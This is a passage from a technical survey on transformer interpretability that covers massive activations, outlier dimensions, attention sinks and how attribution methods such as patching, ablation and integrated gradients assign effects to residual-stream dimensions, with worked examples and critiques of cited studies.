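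### Setting the values to zero or to their mean

Researchers first noticed these dimensions because models failed without them. In *Massive Activations Are Architecturally Robust*, Vemula (2026) recounts that Kovaleva and colleagues disrupted BERT in 2021 by ablating its outlier dimensions, and that Dettmers and colleagues identified outliers in 2022 as the main obstacle to running large models at low precision. These results did not explain why the dimensions matter.

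Sun and colleagues compared two replacements for massive activations. According to Fahradyan and colleagues, performance fell sharply when they set the values to zero, but hardly changed when they used the mean over many inputs. To see what this implies, write the value on a given input as

$$x = \mu + \delta$$

where $\mu$ is the mean and $\delta$ is the part that varies with the input. Setting $x$ to zero removes both parts, while setting it to the mean removes only $\delta$. Any information about the particular text must be in $\delta$, and the model performed almost as well without it. The damage therefore came from losing the constant $\mu$.

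Zeroing a very large value also rescales the rest of the vector after normalization, as it did in the toy model. Suppose a vector has 2,048 entries, one equal to 400 and the others about 1 in size. Its root mean square is about 8.9, so after RMSNorm the large entry is about 45 and the others are about 0.11. If a researcher sets the large entry to zero before RMSNorm, the others stay near 1, about nine times their usual size. If performance then collapses, this shows that the model depends on the large value, but the cause could be the missing constant, the changed scale of the other entries, or both.

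The mean used in mean replacement has to come from the same kind of token. In the table above, the dimension with a massive activation has a mean of 4.5 over all tokens, so replacing the activation of 400 with that mean would be almost as drastic as replacing it with zero.

Many studies compare the damage from zeroing the extreme dimensions with the damage from zeroing an equal number of random dimensions. This comparison shows that the extreme dimensions matter more than typical ones, but it is biased toward that result because typical values are already close to zero, so zeroing them barely moves the vector. A stricter control would move the vector the same distance in a random direction.

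### How an early MLP produces massive activations

Massive activations appear suddenly. *A Single Layer to Explain Them All* (Shi, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tracks the first token through Qwen3-4B. Its values were similar in size to those of other tokens until layer 7, where they grew several hundredfold. They then stayed nearly constant through the middle layers, because the later blocks added little in the dimensions with massive activations.

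Within layer 7, the growth starts at the RMSNorm before the MLP. The first token's vector is unusually large in the dimensions where this RMSNorm has its largest learned scales, so after normalization it is larger than other tokens' vectors. The MLP then amplifies it much more. Shi and colleagues conclude from further tests that the MLP is the main cause and that the normalization regulates how large the values become.

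Mao and colleagues looked for the part of the MLP's input that triggers this. They gave Llama 3.2 1B, a small model with 2,048 dimensions, random five-token sequences to rule out any effect of meaning. One sequence began with the Czech word "stejně". In the normalized input to the second block's MLP, this token had a value of 8.8 in dimension 894 and values below 2 in magnitude in all other dimensions. The other four tokens had values between −0.8 and 1.0 in dimension 894. Only the first token had massive activations after the MLP. Mao and colleagues call dimension 894 the "massive activation gating channel", referred to here as the gating dimension.

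The arithmetic of the MLP explains how a value of 8.8 can lead to values in the hundreds. Most recent models use a gated MLP, in which each MLP neuron $j$ has two sets of input weights, $g_j$ and $u_j$, and one output vector $w_j$. For a normalized input $h$, the MLP adds

$$y = \sum_j \text{SiLU}(g_j \cdot h)\,(u_j \cdot h)\, w_j$$

to the residual stream. The vectors $w_j$ are the columns of what papers call the down-projection matrix. The function SiLU leaves large positive numbers almost unchanged and turns large negative ones into almost zero.

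Now let the entry of $h$ in dimension $i$ grow to a large positive value $x$ while the others stay fixed. The product $g_j \cdot h$ approaches $g_{ji}x$, and $u_j \cdot h$ approaches $u_{ji}x$. If $g_{ji}$ is negative, SiLU switches the neuron off. The output is then approximately

$$y \approx x^2 \sum_{j:\, g_{ji} > 0} g_{ji}\,u_{ji}\,w_j$$

The output grows with the square of $x$, so raising $x$ from 1 to 8.8 multiplies it by about 77. In some models the gating dimension must be strongly negative instead, and the neurons that stay on are those with negative $g_{ji}$.

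Mao and colleagues computed the contribution of every MLP neuron to this sum for each of the 2,048 input dimensions. For dimension 894, a single neuron, number 1417, accounted for 99.98% of the total squared contribution, the highest concentration of any dimension. This neuron's output vector has very large entries in a few dimensions and small ones elsewhere. A large value in dimension 894 therefore adds a multiple of this vector to the stream, and the vector's few large entries become the massive activations, a sparse output that squaring alone would not produce.

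Mao and colleagues found one gating dimension in each of six models, always in an early block. In five of the models, two or three MLP neurons were mainly responsible for it. Dimensions in the table are numbered from 0.

| Model | Gating dimension | Value that triggers massive activations | Location of the MLP | Number of main MLP neurons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 894 | Large positive | Second block | One |
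| DeepSeek-R1 8B | 717 | Large positive | Second block | Two |
| Llama 2 7B | 310 | Large positive | Second block | Two |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 1395 | Large negative | Second block | Three |
| Ministral 3 3B | 2 | Large negative | Third block | Two |
| QwQ 32B | 4626 | Large negative | Fifth block | Two |

Mao and colleagues tested whether putting the largest entry of a vector in a particular dimension is enough to trigger massive activations. They fed the MLP of Llama 3.2 1B random vectors with a few very large entries. Massive activations appeared when they moved the largest entry to dimension 894, but not when they moved it to dimension 0 or 1742.

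*The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink* (Shangwen Sun and colleagues, 2026) gives a different account of the same MLP. As Mao and colleagues describe it, the paper treats SiLU as leaving its input unchanged. Each output dimension $k$ is then a quadratic function of the input, $h^\top S_k h$, where the matrix $S_k$ depends only on the weights. In a few output dimensions, the leading eigenvalue of $S_k$ is much larger than in the rest, so an input along the right direction produces huge values in those dimensions.

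Mao and colleagues object that SiLU changes its input a great deal in most models. For first tokens, the cosine similarity between the values before and after SiLU was 0.97 in Llama 2 7B, but 0.23 in Qwen2.5 1.5B and 0.30 in QwQ 32B. This counts more against the approximation than against the general picture, since in both accounts the output grows with the square of the input and the weights determine in advance which dimensions become extreme. The accounts differ mainly on the trigger, which is a direction in one and a single dimension in the other.

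### Attention sinks

An attention sink is a token that receives a large share of attention regardless of its meaning. The softmax function makes each head's attention weights sum to 1, so a head must attend to something even when no token is relevant. Many heads then attend to the first token. Macocco and colleagues describe the sink as a way to reduce a head's contribution when it isn't useful.

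Massive activations give the head a stable target. In the earlier example, RMSNorm turned the entry of 400 into 45 and reduced all others to about 0.11. After normalization, the first token's vector is therefore nearly the same in every text, whatever the token is. Its key vector, which queries from later tokens match against, is also nearly constant, so a head can learn queries that always match it. As expected from this explanation, Shi and colleagues found that the first token's vector keeps almost the same direction across inputs after layer 7, and that attention sinks begin in the next layer.

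To test the connection, Mao and colleagues ran Llama 3.2 1B on ten ordinary sentences, overwrote only the first token's value in dimension 894 at the MLP's input, and measured the average attention to that token in the next block. The first token received 89% of the attention at its natural value of 8.8, and about 46% when they set the value to −7.5 or lower. Not all of that 46% reflects a sink. Perfectly even attention in a ten-token sentence would give the first token about 29%, because the first token can attend only to itself and the next few have few tokens to attend to.

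The share stayed near 89% for every value from −2.5 upward, including values around 0, which other tokens have without becoming sinks. This is a problem for the idea of a single gate. Either the first token still had massive activations at 0, in which case something else in its vector can trigger them, or it did not, in which case the sink can persist without them. A strongly negative value in dimension 894 can weaken the sink, but an ordinary value is not enough to remove it.

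Evidence also suggests that massive activations do not exist only to create sinks. Vemula cites work by Kaul and colleagues, who changed the softmax so that attention weights could sum to less than 1. This removed the sinks but not the massive activations.

Shi and colleagues suspected that such a rigid first-token vector limits attention. They masked some of the dimensions with large RMSNorm scales in the attention input, which weakened the sinks without removing them. Without further training, this raised a fine-tuned Qwen3-4B's average score on five benchmarks from 64.43 to 64.91. The gain is small, but it suggests that the sink's usual strength is not essential.

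### Outlier dimensions and frequent words

The outlier dimensions in the last layer affect the output more directly, because the unembedding matrix takes them as input. Macocco and colleagues used each of their eight models to predict the next token after every text fragment, first normally and then with the outlier dimensions set to zero.

| Model | Outlier dimensions | Accuracy | Accuracy with outliers at zero | Distinct tokens predicted | Distinct tokens with outliers at zero |
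|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 12B | 36 | 43.0% | 34.3% | 7,504 | 11,116 |
| Mistral 7B | 28 | 46.6% | 41.9% | 6,334 | 7,098 |
| Llama 3 8B | 12 | 49.2% | 41.8% | 8,034 | 12,030 |
| OLMo 2 13B | 24 | 52.1% | 41.0% | 8,317 | 13,320 |
| Qwen 14B | 38 | 49.9% | 32.2% | 8,171 | 11,233 |
| OPT 13B | 4 | 42.7% | 42.5% | 7,911 | 9,026 |
| Gemma 9B | 6 | 48.4% | 48.0% | 8,229 | 8,539 |
| StableLM 12B | 23 | 49.4% | 30.2% | 8,029 | 1,821 |

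Zeroing the same number of random dimensions never changed accuracy by more than 0.1 percentage points. In the first five models, removing the outlier dimensions also made predictions more varied, because the models chose common words less often. Conversely, when the researchers kept only the 36 outlier dimensions of Pythia 12B and set the other 5,084 to zero, the model predicted "the" for 15,272 of the 50,000 fragments. Its accuracy was 4.7%, compared with less than 0.1% when they kept 36 random dimensions instead.

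Guessing common words is a sensible default, since "the" and "a" alone make up 7.5% of the correct answers. To see how the model implements it, one can split the logit of a token $t$ into two sums:

$$\text{logit}_t = \sum_{i \in O} U_{t,i}\,x_i \;+\; \sum_{i \notin O} U_{t,i}\,x_i$$

Here $O$ is the set of outlier dimensions, $x_i$ is the value of dimension $i$ after the final normalization, and $U_{t,i}$ is the weight that connects dimension $i$ to token $t$. If the outlier dimensions have nearly the same values on every input, the first sum adds a nearly constant amount to each token's logit.

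When Pythia 12B predicts a less common word than "the", its outlier dimensions still raise the logit of "the", but its other dimensions outweigh them. Macocco and colleagues looked at contexts where the model predicts "States" and found that the outlier dimensions added about 5 to the logit of "the", as much as in contexts where the model predicts a common word. Adding 5 to a token's logit multiplies its odds by about 150, but the other dimensions raised the logit of "States" by even more. The same pattern held for other words and, with two exceptions, for the other models they could test.

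Pythia 12B seems to have first learned that common words are a good guess, and only later moved this knowledge into a few outlier dimensions. After 500 training steps, the model had only one outlier dimension but already predicted words such as "the" and "of" too often. By step 4,000 it had 38, and zeroing them reduced accuracy by only 0.4 points. This drop grew to 5.4 points by step 64,000 and 8.7 points in the final model.

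The mechanism is common but not universal. In OPT 13B and Gemma 9B, the contributions of the outlier dimensions cancel almost exactly when the unembedding adds them up, so zeroing those dimensions has little effect. Zeroing them in StableLM 12B greatly reduces accuracy, but the model then predicts fewer distinct tokens, not more. Macocco and colleagues note that Puccetti and colleagues (2022) saw the reverse effect in BERT, which predicted common words more often after they removed its extreme dimensions. The two studies chose their dimensions differently, and BERT fills in missing words instead of predicting the next one.

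### Rebuilding the outlier in a protected stream

If massive activations are a useful part of the computation, a model should develop them even when its architecture makes them unnecessary. Vemula tested one version of this idea. A model may need massive activations because its residual stream has to hold both working memory and the final answer, and a stable value in a fixed dimension protects something from being overwritten. If so, a model with a separate stream for the answer should not need them.

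Vemula's model has a scratch stream $D$, which every block can write to and partly erase, and a protected stream $C$, which blocks can only add to. By the end of training, the model predicts tokens from $C$ alone. After each block, it updates $C$ by

$$C_\ell = C_{\ell-1} + c_\ell\,P(D_\ell)$$

where $c_\ell$ is a learned gate between 0 and 1 and $P$ is a learned map that starts as the identity. Vemula trained models with 160 million and 290 million parameters and compared them with standard transformers at nearly the same loss. Another comparison model normalized its query and key vectors, which is known to weaken outliers.

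For each stream, Vemula found the dimension with the most prominent outlier. In the table, "size ratio" is the largest mean absolute value of any dimension divided by the median across dimensions. "First-token ratio" is the prominent dimension's size at the first token divided by its average size over all tokens. "Persistence" is the fraction of layers where that dimension is the top outlier.

| Stream in the 290M models | Size ratio | First-token ratio | Persistence |
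|---|---|---|---|
| Standard residual stream | 28.3 | 1.01 | 0.92 |
| With normalized queries and keys | 6.8 | 0.13 | 0.50 |
| Protected stream | 7.0 | 3.36 | 0.58 |
| Protected stream, stronger pressure to add rarely | 6.3 | 4.69 | 0.96 |
| Scratch stream | 17.8 | 2.63 | 0.50 |

The protected stream developed an outlier in dimension 22, the same dimension as in the scratch stream. It was smaller than the standard model's outlier but more specific to the first token. When Vemula penalized additions to the protected stream six times as strongly, the outlier became more persistent and even more specific to the first token. The 160M model also developed a first-token outlier in its protected stream. Vemula concludes that models rebuild massive activations wherever they read their answer from, and that the activations therefore have a function.

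A simpler possibility is that the outlier in dimension 22 of the protected stream $C$ was copied from $D$ and serves no purpose in $C$. Each addition to $C$ is a transformed copy of $D$, and the transformation starts as the identity, so an outlier in $D$ will pass into the same dimension of $C$ unless training removes it. Attention reads mainly from $D$, with only a small contribution from $C$, so if the model used the outlier for attention sinks, it would need the outlier in $D$.

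The standard model is also a weak example of what the experiment was meant to remove. Its most prominent dimension is about as large on other tokens as on the first (a first-token ratio of 1.01), which makes it an outlier dimension and not a massive activation. Vemula trained only one model per configuration, and the 290M models predicted text less well than the 160M ones (perplexity of about 56 versus 41). The experiment shows that a separate answer stream doesn't prevent outliers, but it is weak evidence that the model needs them there.

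### A possible role in robustness

Fahradyan and colleagues propose that extreme values make a network less sensitive to small changes in its input. An MLP neuron with a ReLU nonlinearity is on when $w \cdot x + b$ is positive and off otherwise. The distance from an input $x$ to the boundary between the two states is

$$\frac{|w \cdot x + b|}{\lVert w \rVert}$$

For a neuron with $w = (0.6, 0.8)$ and $b = 0$, the input $(1, -1)$ lies 0.2 from the boundary, so a small change can switch the neuron on. The input $(100, -1)$ lies 59.2 away. If one entry is large enough and every neuron gives it enough weight, a small change to the input will not switch any neuron on or off.

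In training runs on images and text, the researchers found that large activations grew at about the same time as networks became harder to fool with adversarial perturbations, which are tiny input changes chosen to alter the prediction. Zeroing the four largest activations in a small GPT trained on Shakespeare reduced the share of predictions that survived an attack from 59.4% to 1.95%, and zeroing the six largest in Pythia 160M reduced it from 6.6% to 1.0%. Zeroing random activations had little effect.

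These ablations have the weakness already described. Zeroing also roughly halved ordinary accuracy in both models, and a network outside its normal operating range may be fragile for many reasons. Replacing the activations with their mean would be more informative, because it would keep them large and so should preserve the robustness if size alone explains it. The theory also leaves out attention and normalization. In a transformer, RMSNorm divides the whole vector by a number that one extreme entry can dominate, which changes the distances that the argument depends on.

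### Shares of the variance

Ranking dimensions by size or by variance can give very different results, since a dimension with a huge but constant value has no variance. Chakraborty, Sengupta and colleagues (2026), in *Latent Performance Profiling of Large Language Models*, measured variance across tokens in eight models with 0.5 to 14 billion parameters. On average, the dimension with the highest variance accounted for about 9% of the total variance (1% to 17% across models), and the top five together for about 19% (4% to 31%).

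If 4,096 dimensions shared the variance equally, each would have 0.024%, so 9% is about 370 times an equal share. On average, though, more than four-fifths of the variance lies outside the top five dimensions. Chakraborty and colleagues found that capping the values in those five at three standard deviations did not change how the eight models ranked on measures of how widely variance is spread across dimensions.

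These figures describe the last layer. In the middle layers, nearly all of the variance lay along one direction in all eight models. Fahradyan and colleagues cite Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues, who attribute this kind of compression to massive activations. The explanation is arithmetically plausible. If one token in 100 has a value of 400 in some dimension and the others have values near zero, that dimension has a variance of about 1,600. If each of 2,047 other dimensions has a variance of 1, the extreme one accounts for 44% of the total, and for nearly all of it if the others vary much less. De Varda and colleagues left out the first token for a similar reason. Most of this variance only separates the first token from the rest. Extreme dimensions can also distort cosine similarity, a common measure of how alike two vectors are.

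### Content or constant offset

The evidence for a constant offset is strongest for massive activations. Sun and colleagues found that replacing them with their mean barely changed performance, and Shi and colleagues found nearly the same first-token vector for inputs from different tasks. The last-layer outlier dimensions also behave much like a constant in the example of "the" and "States". Their size seems to come largely from fixed weights. In Pythia 12B, 20 of the 39 unusually large bias terms in the final normalization belong to outlier dimensions, and a bias adds the same amount on every input.

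A massive activation can be constant across texts and still differ between tokens. A probe could identify the first token of almost any text from this activation alone, and the model uses the difference when it treats the token as a sink. In this sense the activation carries information about a token's position or role, though little or none about the subject of the text. The test by Sun and colleagues replaces the value with its mean for first tokens, which preserves this information, so the test cannot show that the activation lacks it.

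Outlier dimensions may also carry some information about the next word. Macocco and colleagues found that the values of many outlier dimensions in the last layer correlate with how common the predicted token is, while the correlations for most other dimensions are close to zero. These correlations require the values to vary, so the model may slightly adjust its preference for common words from one context to the next, though the fixed part of that preference is much larger.

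Setting a dimension to zero removes both the fixed preference and this adjustment, so the accuracy losses in the table of eight models do not show how much the adjustment matters. Replacing each outlier dimension with its mean would remove only the adjustment. If the dimensions only supply a fixed preference, accuracy in Pythia 12B should return from 34.3% to almost 43.0%. Any remaining loss would come from removing the adjustment, and researchers could then look for the words or contexts that account for it.

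## How an effect is attributed to one dimension

An attribution method divides a change in a model's output among the dimensions of the residual stream. A dimension's score can differ in size or even in sign between methods, because the methods hold different things fixed while the dimension changes.

Suppose a researcher runs a model on two inputs, A and B, and measures one number $F$ on each, such as the logit of one word minus the logit of another. Let $x^A$ and $x^B$ be the residual-stream vectors at one layer and token, and let $\delta = x^B - x^A$. The running example has three dimensions and a linear output, $F(x) = w \cdot x$.

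| | Dimension 1 | Dimension 2 | Dimension 3 | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Output weight $w_i$ | 3 | −3 | 0.5 | |
| Value on input A | 1 | 0 | 1 | 3.5 |
| Value on input B | 2 | 1 | 3 | 4.5 |
| Change $\delta_i$ | 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| $w_i\delta_i$ | 3 | −3 | 1 | 1 |

### Direct contribution to a logit

The cheapest score is the last row of the table,

$$c_i = w_i\,\delta_i$$

For the difference between two logits, $w$ is the difference between the two words' unembedding vectors. The score $c_i$ measures how much of the output difference the unembedding reads from dimension $i$ of the final vector. Computing it for every dimension takes only two ordinary runs. Each final value is a sum of what the blocks wrote, so $c_i$ can also be split by block.

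The score omits any effect a dimension has through later layers. A value in layer 3 might determine which positions twenty later attention heads attend to and still have a direct contribution of zero.

### Ablation and activation patching

To include those indirect effects, a researcher replaces the value of dimension $i$ with some number $r$ and lets the model recompute all later layers:

$$E_i(r) = F\big(x^A \text{ with } x_i \leftarrow r\big) - F(x^A)$$

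Zero ablation sets $r$ to 0, and mean ablation sets it to the dimension's average. Resample ablation takes $r$ from a randomly chosen input and averages the effect over several draws. Activation patching sets $r = x_i^B$.

| Replacement in run A | Dimension 1 | Dimension 2 | Dimension 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | −3 | 0 | −0.5 |
| Mean of A and B | 1.5 | −1.5 | 0.5 |
| Value from B | 3 | −3 | 1 |

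Zero-ablating dimension 2 has no effect on the output, because the dimension's value on input A is already zero, but patching it moves the output by 3. Zero ablation tests whether the output depends on the value being there at all, and mean ablation tests whether it depends on how this input differs from a typical one. Resampling measures how much the output varies over the dimension's normal range. Its average effect is the same as that of mean ablation in a linear model, but not in general. Patching measures how much of the difference between A and B passes through the dimension.

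Every replacement needs its own run, so ranking 4,096 dimensions by patching takes 4,096 runs for one layer and token, and about 13 million for 32 layers and 100 tokens. MLP neurons are even more numerous. In *AtP*, Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024) count 2.7 billion neuron activations for a 1,024-token prompt in Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model.

### Gradient estimates

Attribution patching, which Neel Nanda proposed in 2022, estimates all of these patching effects at once. It multiplies each activation difference by the slope of the output in run A:

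$$\text{AtP}_i = \delta_i\,\frac{\partial F}{\partial x_i}\bigg|_{x^A}$$

The result is the effect patching would have if the output kept its initial slope. Two forward passes and one backward pass give a score for every dimension at every layer and token. In the linear example, the slope is $w$, so the scores are again 3, −3 and 1.

A dimension can raise the output on some prompts and lower it on others, so signed scores may cancel when averaged. Kramár and colleagues therefore average the absolute values over prompts and rank components by the result. They then patch the highest-ranked components individually to remove false positives.

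In *Causal Dimensionality of Transformer Representations*, Sarkar and Deka (2026) write the same formula for a whole residual-stream vector, which gives one score per dimension, but they checked its accuracy on 1,000 SAE features. The scores had a correlation of 0.838 with exact patching (above 0.95 among the top 5% of features), but only 0.36 with zero ablation and 0.19 with mean ablation. Scores that estimate the effect of patching well can therefore be poor estimates of the effect of ablation.

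Integrated gradients replace the slope at one point with the average slope on the way from A to B:

$$\text{IG}_i = \delta_i \int_0^1 \frac{\partial F}{\partial x_i}\big(x^A + t\,\delta\big)\,dt$$

The scores add up exactly to the effect of patching the whole vector, so the method divides that effect among the dimensions. In practice, one approximates the integral with $S$ steps, each needing a forward and a backward pass. All dimensions move together in this formula. If only dimension $i$ moved, the integral would equal its patching effect, which one can measure directly with a single run. *When Attribution Patching Lies* (2026) distinguishes these two versions for attention heads and uses the one that moves each head separately, which takes $S$ backward passes per head.

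### A learned mask

Scores for single dimensions do not reveal which dimensions work well as a group. A learned mask searches for the group directly. It has one entry $m_i$ per dimension, equal to 1 if the dimension takes its value from B and 0 if it keeps its value from A. Training minimizes

$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\big(F(x^A + m \odot \delta) - F(x^B)\big)^2\Big] + \lambda \sum_i m_i$$

where $\odot$ multiplies matching entries and $\lambda$ sets the price of including another dimension. There are $2^d$ possible masks, so researchers usually let each $m_i$ vary between 0 and 1 during training and round it afterwards.

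In the example, the best small mask contains only dimension 3, and patching it moves the output from 3.5 to 4.5. A researcher who picked the two highest absolute scores would choose dimensions 1 and 2, and patching both would not change the output.

| Method | Runs for one dimension | Runs for all $d$ dimensions |
|---|---|---|
| Direct contribution | 2 forward | 2 forward |
| Ablation | 2 forward | $d+1$ forward |
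| Activation patching | 3 forward | $d+2$ forward |
| Attribution patching | 2 forward, 1 backward | Same |
| Integrated gradients | 2 forward, then $S$ forward and backward | Same |
| Learned mask | Trains all dimensions together | Often hundreds or thousands, forward and backward |

Mean ablation also needs enough runs to estimate the mean, and resampling needs one run per draw.

### Every score depends on the basis

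Rotating the example's axes by 45 degrees in the plane of dimensions 1 and 2 turns the first two axes into $(1,1,0)/\sqrt2$ and $(-1,1,0)/\sqrt2$ and leaves the third unchanged.

| | Axis 1 | Axis 2 | Axis 3 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original weight × change | 3 × 1 = 3 | −3 × 1 = −3 | 0.5 × 2 = 1 | 1 |
| Rotated weight × change | 0 × 1.41 = 0 | −4.24 × 0 = 0 | 0.5 × 2 = 1 | 1 |

The total is still 1, since a rotation preserves the product $w \cdot \delta$. But the two largest terms have vanished, and the whole effect now seems to come from the third axis. For any axis $u$ of length 1, the term is $(w \cdot u)(\delta \cdot u)$, which always lies between

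$$\tfrac12\big(w\cdot\delta - \lVert w\rVert\lVert\delta\rVert\big) \quad\text{and}\quad \tfrac12\big(w\cdot\delta + \lVert w\rVert\lVert\delta\rVert\big)$$

In the example, these limits are −4.73 and 5.73, and some choice of axes reaches both at once, leaving the third term at zero.

Patching has the same property. The effect of patching along any axis $u$ is $F(x^A + (u\cdot\delta)\,u) - F(x^A)$, and patching dimension $i$ is the case where $u$ points along that dimension. A transformer and its rotated copy behave identically, but their dimensions have different scores, so a score of 3 for dimension 1 describes the computation in one set of coordinates.

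### Normalization couples the dimensions

The methods agreed in the example only because the output was linear. If we apply RMSNorm to the example's vector first, as a real model would, the output is 4.29 on input A and 2.08 on input B. The change is now −2.20 instead of 1, because the vector for B is much longer.

| Method, with RMSNorm | Dimension 1 | Dimension 2 | Dimension 3 | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
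| Direct contribution of normalized values | −0.90 | −1.39 | 0.08 | −2.20 |
| Direct contribution with A's divisor held fixed | 3.67 | −3.67 | 1.22 | 1.22 |
| Activation patching | 0.75 | −3.79 | −1.82 | −4.86 |
| Attribution patching | 1.53 | −3.67 | −3.06 | −5.21 |
| Integrated gradients | 1.39 | −2.37 | −1.23 | −2.20 |

Dimension 1 has a negative direct contribution but a positive patching effect. Its value rises from 1 to 2, but its normalized value falls from 1.22 to 0.93 because the divisor for B is larger. If only dimension 1 changes, the divisor grows less and the output rises. Dimension 3 has a positive weight, but patching in its larger value lowers the output by 1.82 because the larger divisor shrinks dimension 1's contribution.

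The direct contributions and integrated gradients add up to the true change, but they divide it differently. Holding the divisor fixed restores the proportions of the linear example but gets the sign of the total wrong. None of these rows is a mistake, but a paper that reports one has to specify how it treated the normalization.

*How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) uses relevance patching, which changes the gradient partly for this reason. It multiplies the same activation difference by a gradient from a replacement model. The replacement model has the same forward pass as the original, but its backward pass uses different rules for activation functions, RMSNorm and the products inside gated MLPs.

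### Saturation

Attribution patching can miss a dimension with a large effect because a gradient measures only how the output responds to small changes around the starting point. Suppose a dimension feeds a sigmoid, $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$, and its value falls from 8 on input A to −2 on input B. The sigmoid's output drops from 0.9997 to 0.12, a change of −0.88. But the slope at 8 is only 0.000335, so attribution patching predicts a change of −0.0034, less than 1/250 of the actual change.

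This happens in attention. If only one key changes, the softmax reduces to a sigmoid of the dot product between the key and the query, and Kramár and colleagues found many such misses in Pythia 12B. For queries and keys, they correct this by recomputing the softmax exactly and using the gradient only for the rest of the model. A residual-stream dimension has no equally simple correction, because many heads and MLP neurons read it at once.

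*When Attribution Patching Lies* instead adds the next term of the Taylor series, which for one dimension gives

$$E_i \approx \delta_i\,\frac{\partial F}{\partial x_i} + \tfrac12\,\delta_i^2\,\frac{\partial^2 F}{\partial x_i^2}$$

The standard version needs two backward passes per head and prompt instead of one. It should help when the output curves moderately along the path. For the sigmoid, it brings the estimate only to about −0.02, because the function's slope and curvature are both tiny around 8.

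Attribution patching's errors may be concentrated in few enough components to correct individually. In GPT-2, *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements* (2026) finds that four components account for 80% of the total error. A component's error on one set of prompts also correlates strongly with its error on another, so patching a few components exactly on some prompts can improve the estimates on other prompts.

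### Later layers that compensate

A later block can read a change to a dimension and write an output that opposes it. Suppose that patching a dimension directly raises the model's output by 3, but later blocks then lower it by 2.8. The measured effect is 0.2, which is the correct total but hides the much larger direct effect. Repeating the patch while holding the outputs of later blocks at their original values measures the direct effect alone.

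Compensation also makes gradient estimates sensitive to small errors. Suppose the direct effect is $3$ and the indirect effect is $-2.8$, for a total of $0.2$. If attribution patching overestimates the size of the indirect effect by 5%, it computes $3 - 2.94 = 0.06$, less than a third of the true total. Kramár and colleagues reduce this risk by computing the scores once per layer, each time with the gradient through that layer's output set to zero, and averaging the absolute values of the results. This disrupts the cancellation but requires one additional backward pass per layer. Among MLP neurons, the method corrected three especially large misses. In two of them, the direct effect was 5.35 and 12.2 times the total effect.

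Direct contributions and patching effects can differ widely, as a comparison on reward models shows. A reward model takes a prompt and an answer and returns a score, which developers use to train chat models. The score is a weighted sum of the final vector's entries, plus a constant, $r = w_r \cdot h_{\text{final}} + b_r$, so the direct contribution of any attention or MLP block is the dot product of $w_r$ and the block's output. Nadaf (2026), in *reward-lens*, ranked the 64 blocks of two 8-billion-parameter reward models by this measure and by activation patching. He used one pair of answers, one preferred and one rejected, for each of three kinds of answer quality.

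The rank correlations ranged from −0.445 to 0.125, averaging −0.256 in the Skywork model and −0.027 in the ArmoRM model. On Skywork's helpfulness pair, the last three MLPs had the largest direct contributions (5.60, 1.90 and 0.91), but the first two MLPs (30.31 and 11.53) and the first attention block (6.09) had the largest patching effects.

Early blocks have strong patching effects because their outputs pass through thirty more layers, a route that direct contribution does not measure. Nadaf attributes the weak effects of late MLPs to parallel paths that compensate for them. That cannot be the full explanation for the last MLP, because only the final normalization follows it. This MLP may contribute nearly the same amount to both answers, so exchanging its outputs would change little. The exact correlations mean little with one pair per category, but the two methods clearly identified different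 blocks.

These "attributions" don't use gradients, so the result doesn't contradict Sarkar and Deka's finding that attribution patching agrees well with exact patching. The result also concerns whole blocks, not single dimensions. Patching all 64 blocks for one pair took Nadaf about 30 minutes. At that speed, patching each block's write to each of the 4,096 dimensions separately would take about 85 days, which is why studies of single dimensions often rely on scores that are faster to compute.

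### Effects that do not add up

To second order, the effect of changing several dimensions together is

$$F(x^A+\delta) - F(x^A) \approx \sum_i \left(g_i\delta_i + \tfrac12 H_{ii}\delta_i^2\right) + \sum_{i<j} H_{ij}\,\delta_i\delta_j$$

where $g$ holds the slopes and $H$ the second derivatives. A term in the last sum belongs to a pair of dimensions, and one-at-a-time patching never measures it. Higher-order terms involve three or more dimensions.

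In *The Achilles' Heel of LLMs*, Qin, Yu and colleagues (2025) added random noise to the embeddings of a short text 100 times and ranked a model's units by how much their activations changed. They then set the top-ranked units to zero one after another until perplexity rose at least tenfold. In 21 models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters, this took only 3 to 45 units.

In two small Llama models it took four, and the researchers tested every combination of them.

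| Units set to zero | Perplexity, Llama 3.2 1B | Perplexity, Llama 3.2 3B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 17.92 | 13.47 |
| Any one | 18.12–18.48 | 13.44–13.67 |
| Any two | 18.98–19.68 | 13.86–14.19 |
| Any three | 22.69–24.85 | 15.39–30.22 |
| All four | 1,585,571 | 386,563 |

In the 1B model, zeroing the four units one at a time raises the loss (the logarithm of perplexity) by a total of 0.09 nats, while zeroing all four together raises it by 11.4 nats. A ranking based on single ablations would place these units among many others with small effects. The search stops at the first unit that pushes perplexity past the threshold, which guarantees part of this pattern, but not that zeroing each of the other groups of three would have a mild effect, or that the fourth unit would multiply perplexity by tens of thousands.

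The units that Qin and colleagues call "neurons" are probably each one MLP block's write to one dimension of the residual stream, rather than MLP neurons. They report that the critical units lie almost exclusively in the down-projection matrix, which maps MLP neuron activations back to the residual stream and outputs one number per dimension. Zeroing such a unit would leave whatever other blocks wrote to the same dimension. Zeroing the 1,000 top-ranked units of the two MLP input matrices, whose outputs do correspond to MLP neurons, raised perplexity to no more than about 500, which supports this interpretation. But the paper identifies a unit only by a layer and an index, and its count of over 1.1 billion neurons in a 72-billion-parameter model fits neither interpretation, since such a model has only a few million MLP neurons and fewer than a million layer–dimension pairs.

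The units may well be the ones that write massive activations, which also come from an MLP's down-projection. A test with different multipliers fits this idea. In Llama 3.3 70B, which has seven critical units, halving their values raised perplexity only from 5.54 to 6.09, while setting them to zero raised it to 3.85 million. Reversing their signs raised it to just 25.8. Perplexity seems to depend more on these values being large than on their having the right sign, as one would expect if their main role is to dominate the normalization. However, this interpretation does not easily explain why zeroing up to 1,000 units with the largest activations had a much milder effect.

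The paper argues that the units are not "scale outliers", because the collapse is the same with 16-, 32- and 64-bit numbers. That rules out rounding errors, but not unusually large values. The paper also reports exactly zero change in "RMSNorm values" after the ablation. This is implausible if the term refers to the size of the activations, because the model's output had turned into nonsense.

### Ablating a direction does not remove a concept

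Researchers often train a probe for a concept, remove the direction it found, and conclude from the change in performance whether the model needs the concept. To remove a direction $\hat w$ of length 1, they replace $h$ with

$$h' = h - (h\cdot\hat w)\,\hat w$$

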